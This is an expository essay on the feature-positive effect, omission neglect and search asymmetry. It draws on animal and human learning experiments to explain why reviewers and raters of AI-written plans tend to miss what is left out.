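# The feature-positive effect and the difficulty of noticing what is absent

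## What the feature-positive effect is and why it matters for judging AI output

The feature-positive effect is the finding that people and animals learn or use a rule more easily when it depends on a feature being present than when it depends on that feature being absent. Sainsbury and Jenkins described it in 1967, in experiments on discrimination learning, where a subject has to tell rewarded displays from unrewarded ones. The effect now matters for judging AI output because people judge large numbers of plans, reports and answers written by AI models, and the worst fault in such a document is sometimes an omission.

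A classroom exercise makes the effect easy to see. In *Concepts*, a teaching page from the psychology department at Tufts University, a student gets pairs of three-digit numbers, one pair at a time, chooses A or B, and learns at once whether the choice was right. The first six pairs are:

| Trial | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | 239 |
| 2 | 724 | 639 |
| 3 | 947 | 865 |
| 4 | 421 | 795 |
| 5 | 843 | 261 |
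| 6 | 394 | 756 |

In one version of the exercise, A is always right because each of its numbers contains a 4. This is a feature-positive task, in which the distinguishing feature marks the rewarded display. In the other version, the pairs are the same but B is always right because none of its numbers contains a 4. This is a feature-negative task, in which the feature marks the unrewarded display. Students count as having learned the rule when they make five correct choices in a row. According to *Concepts*, the vast majority learn the feature-positive rule within ten trials, while almost nobody learns the feature-negative rule within twenty.

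The two tasks are equally hard logically, since the same fact (the 4 separates the columns) solves both. The difference seems to come from where students look. A student who compares the right answers in the feature-positive version finds that 147, 724 and 947 share a 4 and a 7, and the fourth number, 421, rules out the 7. In the feature-negative version, the first two right answers share a 3 and a 9, but the third has neither, and no digit appears in every right answer. The 4 appears only among the wrong answers, where a student looking for what the right answers share has little reason to search.

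The exercise illustrates the effect but is weak evidence for it. *Concepts* gives no class sizes or counts. The instructions ask students what a group of numbers have in common, which is an odd way to ask about a missing 4. In the printed sample, the right answer is also always on the same side, so a student could pass by choosing the same letter every time. Controlled experiments do find the same asymmetry. McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986), in *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, gave adults cards of letters, and those for whom a matching pair of letters marked the right answer needed significantly fewer trials. Hearst and Wolff (1989), in *Addition versus deletion as a signal*, describe the effect across species, rewards and senses, often with little or no learning of the feature-negative rule.

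### A plan with a missing step

Suppose a hospital asks an AI model for a plan to move its patient records to a new database. The plan lists the tables to copy, includes a trial run with a small batch, schedules the move for a quiet Saturday night, has the wards work on paper until morning, and explains how to compare the two databases before staff switch over. Each of these steps is sound, but the plan has no step for restoring the old system if the move fails. If the new database starts rejecting medication orders at four in the morning, the staff will have paper forms but no prepared way to return to the old system.

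The missing step is an omission, something a document should contain but does not. A commission error is a wrong or invented statement in the document. If the plan said copying takes forty minutes when it takes nine hours, that would be a commission error, and a reviewer could point to the line.

Under this definition, missing content is an omission only if it should be in the document. The hospital plan also lacks a lunch menu and a history of databases, but it doesn't need them. To find an omission, a reviewer therefore needs some standard for what belongs in the document. A reference is a source, list or complete version that a reviewer can use to check a document for gaps. A reviewer checking a sixty-line plan for commission errors has sixty lines to check and is finished after the last one, even if they missed some errors. Without a reference, checking for omissions has no such stopping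 point, because there is no limit to what the plan might have contained.

Investigators of deception face a similar difficulty. Vrij and colleagues (2025) point out that a liar who leaves something out gives investigators no leads to check, unlike one who invents details that can be shown to be false. Their example is an interviewee who describes a day's activities without mentioning lunch with a certain person. Camera footage or a named witness can expose the gap, and the footage is a reference in the sense used here. Even then, the investigator knows only that the account omits the lunch, which the interviewee may have forgotten.

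Omissions can also make up most of what is wrong with AI output, and the clearest counts come from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) examined AI recommendations on cases that primary-care doctors refer to specialists for advice. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that in that study, which covered 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools, recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from omission and commission separately for six models. Mean omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while mean commission harm never exceeded 0.61. Opus, one of the six models tested, also produced the scores, so their exact size should be treated with some caution. The models in both studies are no longer the newest, and the mix of faults in a database plan may well differ from that in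 a medical recommendation. Still, the figures show that a reviewer who checks only what a document states can miss most of the serious harm.

### Omission neglect and omission bias

Omission neglect is judging from the information given without noticing, or without allowing for, what is missing. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) connects it with a broader tendency that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman summed up as "what you see is all there is", and describes two ways it can happen. People may treat a description as complete, or they may assume that whatever is missing agrees with what is there. A reviewer of the hospital plan might never think about a failed move, or she might think of it briefly and suppose that anyone who planned the trial run so carefully must have planned for recovery too.

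Omission neglect and the feature-positive effect are probably related, but treating them as the same effect requires an argument. The student in the classroom exercise is looking for a rule and gets feedback after each choice, whereas the hospital reviewer may not be looking for anything and gets no feedback until the Saturday night. The student can also see the 4 in the neighbouring number, while the recovery step appears nowhere in front of the reviewer. These differences suggest that the reviewer has the harder job, but an experienced reviewer knows things about databases that no student knows about arbitrary digits, and this could more than make up for it. Judging how far the laboratory result carries over therefore requires evidence about people reviewing documents. That evidence conflicts, and researchers disagree about whether trained reviewers miss omissions more often than wrong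 statements.

Omission neglect is easily confused with omission bias, which is a moral preference for harm by inaction over equal harm by action. Someone with omission bias might condemn a doctor who gives a fatal drug more severely than a doctor who knowingly withholds a life-saving one. They have noticed the inaction and judge it leniently. A reviewer who sees that the hospital plan has no way to undo its changes, and thinks this more forgivable than a wrong command, may be showing omission bias. A reviewer who approves the plan because she never considered that it could fail is showing omission neglect. Pointing out the omission would help only the second reviewer, because the first has already noticed it.

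### How ratings train AI models

A rater is a person who scores or compares AI outputs, often to produce training data. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model stands in for the raters, so developers need less direct human input. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers commonly represent the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to request x, the chance that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = r(x, y) − r(x, y′). The chance is one half when the rewards are equal and approaches one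 as d increases. Finally, developers adjust the original model to make answers with high predicted reward more likely. Human choices of this sort remain in use, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of paid workers.

In a plain comparison, the rater gives the reward model only her choice. If she compares two hospital plans and neither has a recovery step, her choice depends on something else, and the data doesn't record the omission. If only one plan has the step, her choice can reward it, but only if she notices the difference or at least prefers the plan because of it.

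More detailed feedback does not necessarily solve the problem, because it usually attaches to text. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked raters to highlight passages they liked or disliked in AI answers and to tick reasons. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each before-and-after pair became training data. Raters marked 1,303 disliked passages across 277 answers. They could tick reasons such as incompleteness, a lack of useful detail or missing perspectives, but only for a highlighted passage or for the answer as a whole, and only highlighted passages led to rewrites. The model was also told to keep each edit about as long as the original text unless the feedback clearly called for a change.

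To mark the missing recovery step in the hospital plan, a rater would have to highlight a sentence that has nothing wrong with it, perhaps the one about switching over. She could do this easily once she had thought of the step, but highlighting wouldn't help her think of it. Raters also had to consider what they would like to see in a good answer before reading any. This is like building a rough reference from memory, and it may have helped them find more gaps, although the study did not test whether it did.

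### What the reviewer can compare the document with

Studies of reviewing usually report a catch rate, the share of flawed documents, or of flaws planted by the researchers, that a reviewer flags. A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of sound documents that the reviewer flags as flawed. Someone who writes "this plan is incomplete" on every plan will catch the missing recovery step, but won't help the hospital tell incomplete plans from complete ones. The same measures apply to an AI reviewer, a language model asked to find flaws in a document or score it. Both rates are likely to depend heavily on what the reviewer has available, so three situations need to be considered separately.

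**The reviewer has the complete version.** Translation is the standard case, since the original contains everything the translation should. Raters can compare the two sentence by sentence and look for parts of the original with no counterpart in the translation. They still need a special way to record an omission. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had raters highlight errors in the translated text. An omission leaves nothing to highlight, so they added the word "missing" after each translation for raters to mark. Their tutorial translates a German sentence about a dog running outside as "The walked outside." Raters have to mark the omission of the dog as a major error and give the translation 5 out of 100.

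When people can see the original, they seem to handle omissions about as consistently as other errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured how far human raters marked overlapping passages for the same kind of error. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.36 for omissions and 0.37 for mistranslations. Both figures are low, and agreement doesn't measure how many errors raters catch, but there is no sign here that raters are especially weak on omissions. Raters also appear to take the omissions they find seriously. In the data of Kocmi and colleagues, the number of missing items had a correlation of −0.45 with the overall score, close to the −0.52 for major errors and much stronger than the −0.20 for minor ones.

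**The reviewer has only source material.** Someone reviewing a summary of a long report, or an answer drawn from several articles, has no complete version to compare it with. The reviewer can search the sources for what is missing, but has to decide which of their contents belonged in the answer. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), raters judged answers against a set of passages. They marked missing information in the passages and other errors in the answer, where each error was tied to a sentence or part of one. The researchers scored completeness for the answer as a whole. Raters found 75% of the answers incomplete, and when two people independently rated a subset of 300, they agreed about completeness 85% of the time. Two raters who each called three quarters of the answers incomplete at random would agree about 63% of the time, so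 85% is a fair result, but these raters also had passages to search for what was missing.

**The reviewer has only their own knowledge.** None of the reviewer's materials contain the missing item, so the reviewer has to think of it unprompted. Expertise should matter most in this case. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* cites earlier findings that people who know a type of product well are more likely to notice when a description lacks something important, because they bring their own criteria. If a migration plan has no recovery step, a database engineer who has been through a failed migration will probably look for that step first, while a hospital manager may find the plan thorough.

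A reviewer judging a plan usually has to rely on her own knowledge. The hospital asked for a plan because it did not have one, so she has no complete version to compare it with. The manuals for the two databases explain how the software works, but not what this hospital needs on a Saturday night. A standard migration checklist would help a good deal with the items it lists, but she would still have to think of anything it leaves out herself.

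## Learning from a missing feature: pigeons, children and adults

### The dot on the key

In the experiments that Jenkins and Sainsbury published in 1969 and 1970, pigeons pecked at a key, a small disc in the wall of a chamber that the experimenter can light up. Each time the key lit up, it was either plain or marked with a black dot. The feature-positive birds got food for pecking the key when it had the dot, but not when it was plain. The feature-negative birds got food for pecking the plain key, but not the key with the dot.

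A bird that pecked at both displays would get all the food in either task, so the sign of learning was that it stopped pecking at the display that never led to food. Feature-positive birds did this easily. Feature-negative birds usually kept pecking at both displays despite extensive training, according to *A feature positive effect in conditioned suppression* (Reberg and Leclerc, 1977). Both groups saw the same two displays, and food followed half of the trials in each task, so neither poor eyesight nor a shortage of food can explain the difference.

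Pigeons have the same difficulty with much more complex pictures. *Mechanisms of object recognition* (Soto and Wasserman, 2014) describes an experiment in which Edwards and Honig showed pigeons photographs of scenes, some with people in them and some without. Birds that got food for pecking at the photographs with people learned quickly, while birds that got food for pecking at the empty scenes learned slowly. The second group learned no faster than birds that had to learn an arbitrary split, in which pecking at some photographs of people earned food and pecking at others did not. The feature-negative birds could have used one rule (peck if nobody is there) for every photograph, but this does not seem to have helped them learn faster.

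Still, feature-negative animals sometimes learn. In *Production and perception rules underlying visual patterns*, four pigeons got food for pecking at images with a colour flaw and four for pecking at images without one. All eight learned the task. With groups this small, the p-value of 0.029 implies that every bird in the first group learned before any bird in the second. When the flaw was in orientation instead, neither group showed reliable learning in 165 sessions, so a feature's presence helps only an animal that can pick it out.

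Reberg and Leclerc found that rats can learn from a missing feature, though slowly. They trained 16 rats to press a lever for food, then presented a tone, a flashing light or both for a minute at a time. A rat that expects a shock stops pressing, so the drop in pressing measures what it expects. For the feature-positive half of the rats, a shock followed the two signals together but not the first signal alone. For the feature-negative half, a shock followed the first signal alone, and adding the second meant safety. All the rats soon stopped pressing when a shock was due, but the feature-positive rats were much quicker to resume pressing when no shock was due. By the last four of the 32 days, the feature-negative rats that had the light as their safety signal had caught up, while those that had the tone were only beginning to tell the two situations apart.

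### Children and adults

Results with children are less consistent. Sainsbury reported a feature-positive effect in children in 1971, and Zerbel (1984), in *Feature-Value Effect*, found the effect in a study of only six preschoolers aged three to five. All six mastered the feature-positive task, but only half mastered the feature-negative one, even though one condition of the feature-negative training included a statement of the rule. A longer series of experiments, completed in Michigan the next year, at first found no effect in preschoolers, because most of the children in the feature-negative task made no errors. At a different preschool, more children did badly, but far from all. When the material was the kind that researchers use with college students, college students showed the effect but children did not. Perhaps the effect appears only when a task is moderately hard for the learner.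 It may also be less robust than the earlier work suggested.

In that series, when the experimenter said "yes" after a right answer and only took the material away after a wrong one, children made many more errors than when they also heard "no" after wrong answers. Bitgood, Segrave and Jenkins had found the same in 1976. With only "yes" as feedback, a child in the feature-negative task has to learn from two absences, the missing feature and the missing "yes".

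The best-known experiment with adults is by Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980). Participants saw cards with four symbols each, such as a triangle, a square and a star. They guessed whether each card was "good" and learned after every guess whether they were right. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) reports that people needed an average of 17.8 trials to find the rule when the presence of a symbol made a card good, and 62.9 when its absence did. These averages agree with the classroom exercise, though they don't show how many people never found the rule.

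Other designs give a smaller gap. Richardson and Massel (1982), whose work Rassin also describes, gave the same people both kinds of task. A typical participant had to discover that the letter A made a card good in one task and that the absence of the letter E did so in the other. People took an average of 39 trials to discover the positive rule and 59 to discover the negative one. The difference disappeared when they learned a positive rule and then a negative rule about the same letter. Someone who already suspects the A only has to work out what its absence means, so much of the difficulty probably lies in thinking of the right letter, and using its absence afterwards seems fairly easy.

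Rassin's own test produced an even smaller effect. It has ten pages, each showing ten groups of symbols, some with a cat in the middle. On the five positive pages, the presence of a certain symbol predicts the cat, and on the five negative pages, the absence of one does. The 82 students in the first study solved an average of 2.93 positive pages and 2.52 negative ones. About 40% did better on the positive pages, about 40% did equally well on both, and 20% did better on the negative pages. When 66 other students took the test twice, five weeks apart, their scores correlated at only 0.34, which is too weak to justify sorting people into those who are prone to the effect and those who are not.

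The difference may have been small partly because the students could see all ten groups at once and go back over them, whereas the participants of Newman and colleagues had to remember earlier cards. Rassin notes that a person can recognise a symbol that is present, but has to recall one that has gone. Keeping every group in view removes much of the need for recall. However, the two experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether this explanation is correct.

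### Tracking the feature

Hearst and Jenkins proposed in 1974 that animals approach and peck whatever best predicts food, a habit known as sign-tracking. Looney and Griffin (1978), in *A sequential feature-positive effect using tone as the distinguishing feature*, set out how often food follows each cue. In the feature-positive task, food follows the dot every time but follows the lighted key only half the time, because the key is lit on every trial. A bird that follows the best predictor pecks at the dot and gradually stops pecking when the key has no dot. In the feature-negative task, food never follows the dot, so the best visible predictor is the lighted key, at 50%. Because the lighted key is part of both displays, the bird keeps pecking at it whether or not the dot is there.

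Sainsbury (1969), in *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, tested this account's predictions that feature-positive birds peck at the feature and feature-negative birds avoid it, and the results supported both. In another pigeon experiment, with two keys lit side by side, the birds learned which part of a rewarded display to peck before they learned which displays were rewarded.

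The account also implies that feature-negative birds fail partly because they can peck at one part of the display and ignore the feature in another, so they should do better when the feature is hard to avoid. Sainsbury (1971), in *Effect of proximity of elements on the feature-positive effect*, moved the parts of the display closer together, and the feature-negative pigeons improved. The size of the feature matters too. Pigeons showed the usual effect when a black line took up 0.5% of a white display, but when the line took up 7%, the feature-negative birds learned faster than the feature-positive ones.

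A sound is even harder to avoid, because a bird can't get away from it by pecking elsewhere. Looney and Griffin lit a green key on every trial and used a tone as the feature, with five pigeons in each of four groups. When the tone came just before the light, the feature-positive birds learned in 4.8 sessions on average and the feature-negative birds in 8.6. When the tone and light came together, the feature-negative birds learned in 7.6 sessions, while two of the five feature-positive birds hardly ever pecked the key and the other three pecked little. This apparent reversal of the effect may be only a reversal in pecking, since a bird that went to wait by the food tray when it heard the tone would have learned the rule without pecking the key.

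Tracking is a good explanation of what pigeons do at a key, but attraction to a sign of food can't be the whole reason for it. McCoy and Yanko (1983), in *Feature-positive and feature-negative discrimination learning maintained by negative reinforcement in rhesus monkeys*, tested 16 monkeys that pressed panels to stop or prevent electric shocks. Some trials had one red panel and two green ones, and others had three green panels. The monkeys pressed the red panel more often when it signalled shock than when it signalled safety, the opposite of what we would expect if animals simply approached signs of good things and retreated from signs of bad ones. McCoy and Yanko suggest that the monkeys followed the red panel because it was the informative part of the display. Their evidence comes from a small share of the presses, because every monkey had a favourite panel and used it at least 86% of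 the time. The feature-positive monkeys also ended up performing better but didn't learn significantly faster, so the form of the effect varies between experiments.

Pecking also has little to do with adults who guess about cards. McCann and colleagues used matching letters, a relation rather than an object that anyone could reach for, and the asymmetry still appeared. People tended to learn faster when the matching letters were closer together, which resembles the pigeon results. This may be because a match between neighbours is easier to notice.

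### When an absence is as good a clue as a presence

In the usual pigeon experiment, the key goes dark between trials and no food comes. The dot is absent during these gaps as well as on the plain-key trials, so for a feature-negative bird its absence doesn't reliably predict food. In the feature-positive task, the dot appears only on trials with food, so its presence does. This is a flaw in the design, because even an ideal learner with no preference for things it can see would have a reason to treat presence and absence differently.

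Hearst and Wolff therefore removed the gaps. In their first experiment, the key stayed green throughout the session. For some of the 34 pigeons, food became available when a small white square appeared on the green key. For the others, the square was normally there, and food became available when it disappeared. Appearance and disappearance now predicted food equally well. Hearst and Wolff counted each bird's pecks during the food periods and during comparable periods without food, then calculated the share made during the food periods. A score of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

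When the food signal was short, all seven birds in the addition group reached a score of 0.9 by the fourth day, but only one of the seven in the deletion group did. When the signal took up half of the session, seven of ten addition birds reached 0.9 by the tenth day, compared with two of ten deletion birds. The addition birds did not peck significantly more during the food signal than the deletion birds did, which is evidence against the idea that they did better because they had a small white square to peck at. A second experiment, with 24 new birds, removed this target by replacing the square with a tone. After further training, the tone-addition group averaged 0.91 and the tone-deletion group averaged 0.71.

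The third experiment, in which a blue ceiling light replaced the tone, provided weaker evidence. Late in training, the addition birds scored only slightly better than the deletion birds, 0.80 against 0.72, and the difference was not significant. It became significant once the same birds had to learn about the light and the tone in the same sessions, when the scores for the light were 0.81 and 0.70. Together, the experiments show that an appearance is usually a better signal than a disappearance that carries the same information. But scores of around 0.7 mean that the deletion birds had learned something. The extreme failure of Jenkins and Sainsbury's birds was probably due partly to absence itself and partly to either the dark gaps between trials or the way pigeons direct their pecks.

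The remaining difference may arise because attention goes to what is present. This idea fits the results from Hearst and Wolff's pigeons and from the people who had no trouble with a missing letter once they knew that it mattered. It also fits Rassin's finding, in *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence* (2014), that telling participants the solution might lie in something absent made the effect smaller. But "attention" is a loose enough term to fit almost any result. Rassin wrote in 2023 that nobody had tested the main explanations of the human effect, and quoted Lotz and colleagues (2012), who found that no single theory of learning could account for it unless learners give more attention to relevant stimuli than to irrelevant ones.

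### Learning that a feature cancels an expectation

Rescorla and Wagner's rule of 1972 gives a more exact explanation. Each cue has a strength, V, and the animal's expectation of food is the sum of the strengths of the cues in front of it. After each trial, every cue that was present changes by the same formula:

change in V = rate × (outcome − summed V)

The outcome is 1 if food comes and 0 if it does not. The part in brackets is the error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. The value of a cue does not change on trials where the cue is absent. Suppose the rate is 0.3 for both the lighted key and the dot, both values start at zero, and the rewarded trial comes first in each pair.

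| Task | Trial | Expected | Outcome | Change in V | V of key | V of dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-positive | Key and dot | 0 | 1 | +0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| | Key alone | 0.300 | 0 | −0.090 | 0.210 | 0.300 |
| | Key and dot | 0.510 | 1 | +0.147 | 0.357 | 0.447 |
| | Key alone | 0.357 | 0 | −0.107 | 0.250 | 0.447 |
| Feature-negative | Key alone | 0 | 1 | +0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| | Key and dot | 0.300 | 0 | −0.090 | 0.210 | −0.090 |
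| | Key alone | 0.210 | 1 | +0.237 | 0.447 | −0.090 |
| | Key and dot | 0.357 | 0 | −0.107 | 0.340 | −0.197 |

After two pairs of trials, each bird has had two rewarded trials and two unrewarded ones. The feature-positive bird expects 0.697 from the key with the dot (0.250 + 0.447) and 0.250 from the plain key, a difference of about 0.45. The feature-negative bird expects 0.340 from the plain key and 0.143 from the key with the dot (0.340 − 0.197), a difference of about 0.20.

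The gap comes from the first trial with the dot in each task. In the feature-positive task, the dot is present when the first food arrives, so it gains strength from the largest error. In the feature-negative task, the dot can acquire negative strength only by cancelling an expectation of food, so the bird must first come to expect food. After one rewarded trial, its expectation is only 0.3, and the dot loses only 0.09. If the unrewarded trial had come first, the bird would not have expected food, so the error would have been zero and the bird would have learned nothing about the dot.

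The rule does not depend on where an animal pecks, so it can also explain the results of Reberg and Leclerc, who trained rats with tones and lights and explain their findings in these terms. Soto and Wasserman show that a model that learns from errors can also simulate the behavior of the pigeons that looked for people in photographs. The rule is consistent with the results of Hearst and Wolff because it gives strength only to cues that are present, so a square's disappearance gains none, however well it predicts food.

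The rule predicts slower learning in the feature-negative task, but not lasting failure. If training continues, the strength of the key rises towards 1 and that of the dot falls towards −1, and the bird ends up discriminating perfectly. Learning is also only slightly slower than in the feature-positive task. With a learning rate of 0.3, the difference between the displays passes 0.9 after 17 pairs of trials, compared with 14 in the feature-positive task. But adults in Newman and colleagues' experiment needed about three and a half times as many trials for the negative rule, and many pigeons never learned it. A lower rate slows learning in both tasks without changing the end point, so something else has to explain why so many learners never learn the negative rule.

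Tracking could supply the missing part of the explanation, at least for pigeons. If a bird pecks at the bare part of the key and doesn't take in the dot, the dot is left out of the sum. Reward then follows the key on half of the trials, so the key's strength fluctuates around one half and the bird pecks at both displays indefinitely, as Jenkins and Sainsbury's birds did. This combination would also explain why compact displays and large features help feature-negative birds. For people, the equivalent of not taking in the dot may be never considering that a missing symbol could be the answer. This conjecture is plausible given how much a simple hint helped in Rassin's experiment.

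### Learning which plans fail

Suppose a reviewer approves plans for moving hospital databases and later learns which moves went badly. All the failed plans lacked a way to restore the old system. If she looks for what those plans share, she is in the position of a feature-negative learner. She will find features that are present, such as a Saturday night start or a trial run with a small batch, and may spend a long time ruling them out. The adults with the symbol cards had only a handful of candidates to consider, but a plan could lack any number of things, so her task should be harder unless she suspects the recovery step from the start.

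Her feedback is also less reliable than a pigeon's. Many plans without a recovery step succeed because nothing goes wrong on the night, and each success makes the missing step look harmless. She might do better to start from the moves that ran into trouble and were rescued, and ask what their plans share. They all include a recovery step, so the problem becomes a feature-positive one. No experiment here tested this with plans, but it follows from how the effect works in simpler tasks.

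Time pressure could make it harder to learn that a cue prevents an outcome. Lee and Livesey (2012), in *Second-Order Conditioning and Conditioned Inhibition*, taught adults that one cue caused an outcome and that adding a second cue prevented it. People told to be accurate and work at their own pace later rated the second cue as making the outcome less likely. People who had to answer quickly rated it as making the outcome more likely, apparently because they had seen it alongside a cause. In the first of the two experiments, even the hurried group judged the cue correctly when a later task required them to reason about it. A reviewer in a hurry might likewise come to associate recovery steps with troubled migrations, since people use those steps only when a migration is in trouble.

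*Making Absence Visible* (2026) cites Hearst (1989) and Mazor and colleagues (2020) for the point that people often overlook missing information unless someone explicitly guides them to it. Rassin's hint is a mild form of such guidance, but a hint that something may be missing is most useful when only a few things could be missing. A rater who compares two AI-written plans may not even have the chance to learn slowly, because she usually never hears how either plan would have turned out.

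## Seeing and searching for what is missing

The animals and people in those experiments had to work out which feature mattered. In a visual search experiment, people already know what they are looking for, yet an item that lacks a feature can still be much harder to find than one that has it. This is one form of search asymmetry, in which finding A among Bs is faster than finding B among As.

### A plain circle among circles with lines

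In *Search Asymmetry*, Treisman and Souther (1985) showed eight students cards with 1, 6 or 12 scattered circles. In one condition, the target was a circle with a short vertical line through its base, and all the other circles were plain. In the other, the target was a plain circle and all the others had lines. Half of the cards had no target. The students pressed one key if they saw the target and another if they did not, as fast as they could without making errors.

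The usual measure in such experiments is the search slope, the extra time that each additional item adds.

| Target | Slope when the target is there | Slope when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Circle with a line | 4.0 ms per circle | 2.9 ms per circle |
| Plain circle | 19.7 ms per circle | 38.9 ms per circle |

Going from one circle to twelve therefore added about 0.04 seconds to finding the circle with a line and about 0.2 seconds to finding the plain one. Students also missed 13.9% of the plain circles on the 12-circle cards, while error rates in every other condition were below 4%.

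Treisman and Souther explain the difference with feature maps. On this theory, the visual system records each simple feature, such as a colour or a line, in its own map of the whole scene. A person can detect a line somewhere in the scene from any activity in the map for lines, without inspecting the circles one by one. But when every circle except the target has a line, that map is active whether or not the target is there, so the person has to check each circle in turn. Someone who stops on finding the target will check about half of the circles on average, and someone who finds no target will check them all. The slope should therefore be about twice as steep when there is no target, and the students' times fit this prediction.

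A second experiment supported this account in two ways. Mixing triangles in with the circles slowed the search for a shape without a line but not the search for a shape with one, presumably because people looking for the missing line had to inspect every shape. The asymmetry also disappeared when the feature was a colour. People quickly found a green item among red and black ones, and they were about as quick to find the one item that was not green among green ones. An item that wasn't green had to be red or black, so people could look for those colours, whereas a shape without a line had no other feature to look for.

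Later theories mostly keep the idea that certain features guide attention, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Looking for a new preattentive feature*. But a search asymmetry does not always mean that one item lacks a feature. Wolfe, introducing a set of papers on the subject, notes that asymmetries can also arise because one kind of item is easier to classify, or because of the target's location. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, describes a case that is hard to explain with a simple feature account. People spot a mirror-image N among ordinary Ns at once but are slow to find an ordinary N among mirror-image ones, although the letters differ only in the slant of one stroke. Unfamiliarity seems to attract attention in this case.

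The slopes can also be interpreted in more than one way. Treisman and Souther concede that some models in which people process all the items at once can produce the same straight lines. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* (2019) adds that people may give up early on larger displays, which makes a search look less sensitive to the number of items than it is. The students missed many plain circles on the largest cards, so the search for an absence was probably even harder than its slope suggests.

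### Noticing additions and deletions

A person who has seen an earlier version of something can look for changes. Agostinelli, Sherman, Fazio and Hearst (1986) showed people line drawings of many objects and later asked whether new drawings of the same objects had changed. For instance, a car might have gained or lost a bumper. *Recognition of added and deleted details in scripts* (Maki, 1989) reports that people noticed additions better than deletions. Repeated viewing made them better at recognising unchanged objects and noticing additions, but they still detected deletions only at chance level after six viewings.

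In a second experiment, Agostinelli and colleagues told people about the test in advance, showed them a single object and tested them almost immediately. This time, people noticed deletions more often than additions. The researchers proposed that people compare two pictures by starting from one and noticing which of its features the other lacks. Someone who isn't expecting a test starts from the picture in front of them, so they miss a bumper that has been removed. Someone who expects a test starts from the picture in memory and looks for each of its features in the new one.

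The warning alone may not explain the result of the second experiment, which also shortened the delay and cut the number of objects to one. Maki's own experiment is a useful check because it used text and warned readers only after they had finished reading. She had 32 students read six accounts of routine activities, such as making a meal. She then told them that some sentences would have gained or lost details, gave examples, and asked them to mark each sentence as the same or changed. For example, "Karen decided what time to eat" might now say that she decided to eat at about six, or the change might go the other way. Half of the students took the test the same day and half a week later.

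| Test | Change | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | Detail added | 85% | 26% |
| Same day | Detail deleted | 61% | 26% |
| A week later | Detail added | 72% | 26% |
| A week later | Detail deleted | 34% | 39% |

The false-alarm rates are for unchanged sentences of the same original type, which had no detail in the rows for additions and had one in the rows for deletions. After a week, students were no more likely to mark a sentence as changed if it had lost its detail than if it was unchanged, but they could still recognise most additions.

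Forgetting is only part of the reason. Maki showed another 32 students both versions of each sentence side by side and asked which one they had read. Although they could now see the detail, students tested on the same day chose correctly only about 80% of the time when they had read the detailed version, and about 91% when they had read the plain one. Maki suggests that this may be because the plain version is still true. Someone who decided to eat at six did decide what time to eat. Similarly, deleting a recovery step from the hospital's plan would leave every other sentence as true as before.

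Whether a detail was surprising also had no clear effect on how often students noticed its deletion. They noticed the loss of champagne from a sentence about a meal at home about as rarely as the loss of milk. When a detail was added, however, they were better at noticing an unexpected one, such as champagne, than an expected one, such as milk.

The evidence from pictures is less consistent than these results suggest. Uchino and Hakoda (2000), in *Asymmetric Effects of Added Versus Deleted Feature of Stimulus on Recognition Memory*, point out that most experiments use the same two pictures for both changes and only reverse the order. If the simpler picture is also the more normal one, an addition makes it odd and a deletion makes it normal again, so people may be noticing oddness rather than the addition itself. When Uchino and Hakoda separated oddness from the type of change and made the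 additions and deletions similar in size, they found no difference between additions and deletions in drawings of scenes. With familiar objects such as a shirt or a bicycle, people were better at noticing changes away from the normal form than changes back to it, and additions were easier to notice than deletions only when the change was away from the normal form. In another experiment they describe, with pictures of cats, deletions were easier to notice. Mondy and Coltheart, in *Detection and identification of change in naturalistic scenes*, report a similar conflict in earlier work, where one line of research found an advantage for deletions of parts of objects and another found an advantage for additions of whole objects.

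So additions are often easier to notice, but much seems to depend on what the viewer thinks is normal. Knowing what a normal migration plan looks like may help a database engineer notice a missing recovery step.

### Deciding that something is absent

Most reviewers have no earlier version to remember, so they have to infer from the document alone that something is missing. In *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception*, Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021) argue that the senses signal only what is present, and that people must infer absence from what they would expect to detect. Mazor's later example is a shopper looking for a durian, a very strong-smelling fruit. The shopper smells nothing and suspects that the shop has none, then sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working. This helps to justify the belief that they would have noticed a durian, although it gives no information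 about whether the shop has any.

Probability theory gives this inference an exact form. Let p be the chance, before looking, that the item is present, and let d be the chance of noticing it if it is. If people never see an item that is not there, then

P(absent given not seen) = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p(1 − d))

Suppose that 50 of 100 reports contain a certain item, so p = 0.5. A careful reader with d = 0.9 will overlook it in 5 of those 50. She will fail to see it in 55 reports, and it is absent from 50 of them, so the probability that it is absent when she doesn't see it is 50/55, or about 0.91. A hurried reader with d = 0.3 will overlook it in 35 reports and fail to see it in 85, which lowers the probability to 50/85, or about 0.59. With d = 0, a reader would never see the item, and the probability would stay at 0.5.

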